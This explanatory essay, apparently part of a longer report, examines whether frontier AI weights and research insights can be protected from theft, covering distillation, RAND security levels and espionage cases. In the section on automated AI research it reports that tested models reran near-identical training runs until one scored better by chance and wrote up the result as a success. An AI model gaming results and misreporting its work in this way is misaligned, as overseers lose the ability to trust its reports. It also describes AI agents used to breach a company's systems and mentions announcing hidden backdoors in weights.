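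AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that weights can run to terabytes, and that copying them would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. Their size would slow a thief if the company limited outgoing traffic. At a million bits a second, copying one terabyte would take about three months. One terabyte is only an illustration, because leading companies seldom publish the size of their models.

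### Chips, software and a short shelf life

Weights are useless without chips to run them on. Holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training a leading model takes far more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes developers running enormous amounts of text through tens of thousands of chips for months. A thief avoids that expense, so stealing weights is especially attractive to a country short of chips.

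China is short of AI chips, mainly because of American export controls. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use, and estimated how many chips Huawei had installed. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach about 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

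Two data centres are a narrow basis for comparing two countries, but chip production also shows a large gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. China also has Nvidia chips, so its total computing power is higher than Huawei's output, though the US government announced tighter limits on those chips in November 2026.

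The shortage affects how many copies of a stolen model China could run more than whether it could run one. At 13 H100s per copy, the Horinger site could run several thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model, and each copy can serve many users. This estimate is rough because Huawei's chips have a different ratio of memory to computing power than H100s. Several thousand copies would be plenty for an intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign software. A country that wanted AI to do much of its office work and research would need far more, and the United States would keep a large advantage in such uses even if both countries had the same model.

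The shortage of chips resembles the Soviet shortage of uranium in 1945, except that a bomb uses up its plutonium, while the same chips can run one stolen model after another.

The thief also needs software that passes text through the weights in the right order and spreads the work over many chips. A developer's own software may not work on Huawei's chips. Engineers who already run their own large models could probably write a replacement, but it might be slower.

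Stolen weights also go out of date as the developer trains better models. The implosion design that Fuchs passed on was still worth copying four years later, but few people would want a four-year-old AI model. To keep up, the thief has to steal repeatedly or learn to train models as well as the victim does, which takes know-how that the weights do not contain.

### Known losses

The best-known loss of model weights was a public leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta has since let anyone download the weights of later models.

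As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model. This is only weak evidence that none has. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. The thief would want to keep its access secret, and a company that did notice might prefer not to tell its customers. Some of the Los Alamos spies stayed hidden from the public for decades, and a theft of weights could stay hidden as long.

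In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

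Anthropic said the intruders did not reach the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed the access the same day. Anthropic is the only source for what the intruders did not reach, and it had an obvious interest in saying so. But the claim is plausible, because companies have good reason to keep weights apart from their sales and personnel systems. A hostile intelligence service could still have used what Cathedral found, since details of pay and job offers would help it choose whom to recruit.

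### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's skills without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model to give similar ones. The second model has different weights and is often much smaller. It may learn some skills well and others badly.

Even a small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Those examples would fit in a small fraction of a gigabyte. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters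 that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters review, found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says distillation was the core of their strategy and made their development much faster and cheaper, but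 does not say how many months it saved.

Some details in the advisory cannot be right. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used both for later versions of V3. The mistake does not disprove the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

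China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, used distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitments.

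The technique is common, as the ministry said, and is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The two governments are partly arguing about different things, since the American complaint is about how the companies got the outputs and how many they took.

They also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official who knew about the July talks told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason those models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has a motive for its view, since American officials want support for restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work, as Soviet physicists did after 1949.

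Published evidence shows that distillation is widespread in China, but many of the documented projects involve small models or narrow tasks. Nobody outside the six companies knows how well their best models would have done without American outputs. Distillation does not remove the need for computing power, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

A distiller also risks staying behind, much as Soviet engineers did when they copied IBM's mainframes. It cannot collect answers from a model until the model is available, and by the time it has trained its own, the original developer may have a better one. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A company that also does good original research can avoid this.

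### The open-weight lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a rival can get the best of these models without stealing anything. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have released many of the strongest.

Chinese models trail the best American ones, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell whether distillation had been keeping it small, because the United States is tightening its chip controls at the same time.

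The size of the gap is very weak evidence about theft. A short lag may come from good research, published ideas, distillation, stolen know-how or a mix of these. A state that had stolen the weights of a leading model would also be unlikely to publish them, so the theft would probably not affect the open-weight lag.

Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic, for example, used an internal version of Claude to trace the elliptic-curve seeds, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models. Most comparisons rely on benchmarks, or standard tests, and developers can train a model to do well on the kinds of questions those tests contain.

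The lag is more useful for estimating what a theft would be worth. Suppose a thief took the weights of the best closed model on public sale in early December 2026, and open-weight models were nine months behind. Anyone could download a comparable model around September 2027, so the theft would save about nine months. Stealing an unreleased model would be worth more. Nine months is less than the Soviet Union probably saved on the atomic bomb, but AI models improve so quickly that even a few months may matter a lot.

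### Whether weights can be protected

The American research organisation RAND set out the best-known plan for protecting weights in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The lowest, SL1, stops amateurs and untargeted attacks. The highest, SL5, must withstand the world's best espionage organisations, which may employ more than a thousand people and spend years on one operation. The report advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up programmes to detect disloyal insiders.

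Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that SL5 would not require a whole company to work inside a guarded building. Most work in an AI laboratory does not require anyone to read the full weights of the best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. If so, compartmentalising access to weights should hinder research less than compartmentalisation did at Los Alamos, where scientists needed to know about one another's results. But Nevo also said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. AI companies can hardly avoid this risk, because they earn money by letting customers use their models.

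Two years after the RAND report, strong protection for weights was still largely a plan. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society and asked them to rank possible measures. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance. Hardware that would keep weights encrypted or sealed off while the model was running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights came eighth. This ranking suggests that the participants did not expect technical protection alone to be enough. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, and the paper acknowledges that several of its recommendations could bring the company business.

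Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think companies should not try to reach the highest level of security, because they consider protection against a superpower implausible. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become head of AI at Meta. They argue that closing every route to theft could take years of extreme effort, and that the United States would lose the foreign talent it depends on. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated.

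They would instead protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and insiders who want to publish them. A rival state that stole a dangerous model would probably keep it to itself, but anyone who wanted to make a biological weapon could use a published model, and nobody could take it back. They also fear that if a state seemed close to a monopoly on advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage its data centres, so perfect secrecy might make that state less safe.

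One of the cheaper suggestions is for companies to announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief could never fully trust a stolen model. The idea resembles the CIA's plan to feed faulty technology to the Soviet Union.

They are probably right that no company could reliably keep out a determined superpower today. But their argument about staff applies better to ideas than to weights. As Nevo pointed out, a company can let researchers work on new training methods without letting them copy the finished model. They also say little about the value of delay. Security that delayed each theft by six months would fail the SL5 standard, but the thief would get a model that was already going out of date.

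Muffett, a veteran computer security engineer, goes further in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. He thinks RAND's advice would suit a company's personnel database but is useless for something as big as a frontier model. His main evidence is Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T. AT&T supplied its source code to universities for research under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored them, and enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code from about 1975 to 1995. Then Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace Unix, which lost most of its value. Muffett thinks AI is going the same way, only faster. Less than two years after the first big leak of weights, he writes, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers for fun. He concludes that openness will eventually win and that a company should protect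 its position by improving its products faster than its rivals do.

The spread of open-weight models partly supports the case against secrecy, since security cannot preserve a lead for long if a free model can match the best one within months. But the history of Unix does not show that guarding a secret is pointless. Copies of its code circulated for some twenty years before a free system could compete with it, and programmers wrote Linux themselves instead of building it from the leaked code. They could do so on ordinary computers, while training a leading AI model takes a vast data centre. AT&T also had to hand over its source code for universities to study it, but an AI company can let customers use a model without giving them the weights.

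Muffett writes mainly about commercial competition, where a company may attract users and helpers by giving away its software. A government has to worry about what a rival could do with the model in the meantime. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and power stations, even a three-month lead would let defenders fix some of them before an enemy had the same tool.

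## AI know-how and the people who hold it

Stolen weights give a rival one finished model, which soon goes out of date. To build the next one, the rival has to know how the developer designs and trains its models. The most valuable part of that know-how is algorithmic insight, meaning techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build or run. A company cannot keep its insights in one place, because its staff write them into code, discuss them in meetings and remember them when they change jobs.

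### Small secrets and large ones

RAND followed its report on protecting weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which describes an insight by six properties. Four affect how easily the insight leaks: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it in the finished product. The other two affect how much a rival would want it. Transferability is how many kinds of model it can improve, and shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or rivals find it themselves.

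The table applies these properties to a small insight, attention, and a large one, a company's whole system for training a model. Attention is a method for calculating how much each word in a passage should affect how a model processes the others. Apart from the sizes, the entries are rough judgements.

| Property | Attention | A complete training system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
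| Access | Everyone who builds the model | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium | Memory, conversation, notes, code | Code, settings, documents and the skill of its operators |
| Observability | Outsiders can guess at it from how the model behaves | Mostly hidden |
| Transferability | Very wide | Limited, because it suits one company's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Years | Perhaps months, because engineers keep changing it |

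Google researchers published the transformer, a design based on attention, in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it. Experts who advised RAND said that if Google had tried to keep it secret, one overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have revealed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Code-breakers also struggled to protect ideas that were short enough to fit on a page.

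An insight can be worth more than a model because a rival can use it again and again. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, and would still have needed chips, data and engineers to train one, but it could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

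### RAND's five levels

The RAND team based its advice mainly on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person and ten remotely. The experts judged which of 44 routes to an insight each kind of attacker could use and how well security measures would block those routes. The team then adjusted the levels where the attackers looked stronger than the defences. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they cannot show how often insights leak.

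| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices |
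| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and $1 billion | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Even for level 5, the RAND team claims only that it could plausibly stop most such operations.

Compartmentalisation is central to the scheme because no single file contains everything worth stealing. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy employed at the company would reach only one. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas, as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

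The experts worried most about people. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee or trick a current one. AI assistants are a newer danger, because an assistant that can read all of a company's code may show engineers something from a compartment they are not allowed to enter.

A company could reach the first two levels with little disruption. Levels 4 and 5 might need government help, since a company cannot issue security clearances. The facilities could also take years to build and approve. The experts mostly agreed on the cost and effectiveness of the strictest measures, but not on whether they were worth it. Most of those from intelligence considered shielded rooms essential against a hostile state, while some from ordinary computer security doubted it.

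### Who knows the secrets

AI developers employ far fewer people than the Manhattan Project did, but a much larger share of them understand what they are working on. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has since grown to several thousand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ thousands.

| | Manhattan Project | B-2 stealth bomber | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 125,000 at its peak, including perhaps 6,000–10,000 scientists | About 13,000 at its main plant | Thousands at each of the largest |
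| Vetting | By the army | Government clearance | Mostly by the company |
| Changing employers | Rare, and no open rival to join | Mostly to firms under the same secrecy rules | Common, including to direct rivals |
| Publication | Almost none until August 1945 | None about the aircraft until 1988 | Some methods published, others withheld |

The total workforce is a poor measure of how many people could give away a particular insight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to their most important secrets, but he thought only dozens at any one company needed to know in detail how a given breakthrough worked. If he was right, companies could have protected the details much better than they did, though more people would still have had to know the general idea.

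The Manhattan Project recruited heavily from abroad, as AI companies do today. Enrico Fermi was Italian, and Hans Bethe and Klaus Fuchs were German. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Concern about foreign staff is reasonable, because a foreign government can put pressure on a researcher's family at home. But three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were born in the United States, so a ban on foreign staff would have missed most of the spies and excluded some of the project's best physicists.

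The biggest difference is how freely AI researchers change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers in 2025 with very large pay offers. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. British law is stricter, and Google DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

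Researchers can also move to China legally. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. There is no suggestion that he took anything improperly. But an experienced researcher knows which approaches failed and how to tell when a training run is going wrong, and confidentiality agreements can hardly stop anyone from using that judgement. China's chip industry valued ASML's veterans for similar skills.

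AI companies publish less than they used to. Google published the transformer, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have described many of their methods in detail, so a Chinese company may publish a technique that an American company is keeping secret.

Vetting is harder to compare because companies seldom describe it. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that there were basically no background checks. OpenAI had tightened its rules by 2025; the company scanned fingerprints at some doors and kept some technology on computers with no internet connection, according to the Financial Times. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. Stricter vetting would probably catch some spies, but the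 army cleared George Koval to work at Oak Ridge without discovering that he had spent years in the Soviet Union.

### Three cases

In early 2023 a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the theft in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

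They may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders cannot check this, and nobody has published a list of what was taken. The case shows why insights are harder to guard than weights. A discussion forum is useful to researchers because many of them can read it, but that wide access also makes it harder to protect.

The second case involved more complicated secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A grand jury charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors said he avoided detection for about a year partly by pasting material into a notes program, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those.

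Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

Most of what Ding took concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In a sales pitch to potential investors, he said his start-up had experience with Google's system and only needed to copy and improve it. But engineers would still have needed chips and a lot of work to make such a system run. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had built the system, so the verdict is poor evidence of how much time the theft saved.

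The third case has not gone to trial. On 30 September 2026, someone at OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. The company put a camera in the room, which filmed an engineer checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested the engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

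The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have pointed to signs of a Saudi connection, including his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the flight was cancelled. The engineer's lawyer replied that the man who rebooked the tickets was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to Ifeng's *The OpenAI conference room bugging case* (2026).

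None of this shows that he was working for Saudi Arabia, and the original complaint did not say what he meant to do with any recordings. A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk but later released him on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). His trial begins on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

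The planted recorder was a sensible way to steal a small insight. It would have been almost useless for stealing weights or thousands of lines of code, but it could have picked up a few sentences about which new method had worked.

### How soon a rival would find it alone

Stealing an insight saves little time if the rival was about to discover it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best recent example. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained the model.

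Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is good evidence because he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. The head start may have been longer than four months, since OpenAI was reportedly working on the approach by November 2023, which would make it about 14 months. American officials have accused DeepSeek of distillation, so it is also unclear how much of its success was its own work. And rivals got a hint from o1 once it was on sale, as Soviet physicists had from the American hydrogen bomb tests.

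AI may shorten such intervals by looking for insights itself. To test this, Epoch AI picked SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. The method also seems to have come from earlier work that the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report, which amounts to no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

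The researchers then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. These did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the technique, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and abandoned it after several failed experiments. This part of the test resembles stealing a secret more than discovering one, because the models already had the secret. Like the laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from written sources, they seem to have lacked something that the paper did not convey.

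The test covers only one technique, and a rival would have human researchers directing the models. AI can also speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. If this continues, rivals with good models may find insights sooner, and each insight will lose its value sooner.

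It would also blur the distinction between weights and know-how. Once a model can do a skilled researcher's work, a rival that steals its weights also gets some of the judgement that it now has to hire researchers to get.

### If progress comes mainly from scale

AI progress comes from training models with more computing power as well as from insights, and spies cannot steal the data centres that provide it. If computing power matters much more than insights, a rival short of chips will stay behind even if it learns every secret.

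The available figures suggest that algorithmic insights and computing power both matter. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as a threefold gain each year. Developers also increased the computing power used to train leading models about fivefold a year. The combined gain is fifteenfold a year, and algorithmic insights account for about 40% of it on a logarithmic scale.

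These rates give a rough idea of how much time a theft could save. Suppose a rival is progressing at the same pace as the leader and steals a full year's worth of insights that it would not otherwise have had. This triples what it can do with its chips. At a combined rate of fifteenfold a year, a threefold gain takes

log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41 years,

or about five months. In practice the rival would have found some of the insights itself, so the theft would save less.

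Theft can make a rival's methods as good as the leader's, but it can't make up for having fewer chips. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to be about two years ahead in algorithms to draw level (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1). Stealing from a company at the present state of the art would not give it that lead.

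Progress has also been more uneven than averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer. The transformer's advantage over the older design also grew with the computing power used. So the most important insight of the period was never a secret, and developers with the most chips benefited most from it.

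However, a shortage of chips can also make spying more attractive. Researchers find out what works by running experiments, which take computing power. A country with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it gains more from learning someone else's results. DeepSeek said the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek can use that hardware for many models, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that working out how to train a good model can cost much more than the final training run.

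### The case for a lockdown, and the costs

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for locking down AI research. He expected a few years of secret insights to be as valuable as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He thought the United States was accepting large losses to keep advanced chips from China while its companies let equally valuable secrets leak at parties. He wanted companies to vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them closely and have them work in guarded rooms. He thought these measures would stop a determined state only if the government helped.

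He had some personal stake in the argument. After the 2023 break-in, he sent OpenAI's board a memo saying the company was not doing enough to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, but he said the reason was political. The company disputed his account of its security and said it had dealt with the break-in before he joined.

Aschenbrenner argued that secrets can be kept for a short time, citing trading firms such as Jane Street, whose staff could destroy their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation. The example is less reassuring than he suggested, because Jane Street had sued two former traders two months earlier, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy to a rival. They denied it, and the parties later settled. Trading firms also often pay people who leave to stay out of the business for months, which is difficult to do in California.

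He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026. Nobody has shown publicly that such a leak occurred, and the small gap between Chinese and American models does not prove it or rule it out.

Aschenbrenner answered complaints about lost productivity by arguing that America would do better to work at 90% of full speed and keep its edge than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. But some secrets would survive without strict security, and rivals would discover others themselves even with it. Security that slowed research by a tenth would lengthen the lead only if it denied rivals more than a tenth of each year's progress, not counting what they would have discovered themselves. That seems quite achievable, but security that slowed research by half would almost certainly shorten the lead.

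Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows down an AI company. Secrecy added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 bomber, and Leo Szilard blamed it for an eighteen-month delay in the atomic bomb project, which lasted about three years. Each company would bear the burden of its own secrecy, while the whole country would benefit. Aschenbrenner concluded from this that companies would choose too little security unless the government stepped in. He is probably right, even if he overstated how much was leaking.

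Secrecy also makes AI companies harder to oversee. Because OpenAI did not report the 2023 break-in, the FBI could not check whether the hacker really was a private individual. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public about risks. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but level 4 adds reviews of what staff publish, which a company could use to suppress criticism as well as to protect secrets.

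Secrecy can also harm safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and the method has since helped other developers make models that follow instructions. If they had kept it secret, rival models might have been less capable for a while, but also harder to control.

Governments could let a few cleared inspectors see information withheld from the public. But each inspector is another person who knows the secret, and inspectors tend to gather in one place information that a company has kept separate. For example, the six pages on the hydrogen bomb that John Wheeler lost on a train came from a history compiled for a congressional committee.
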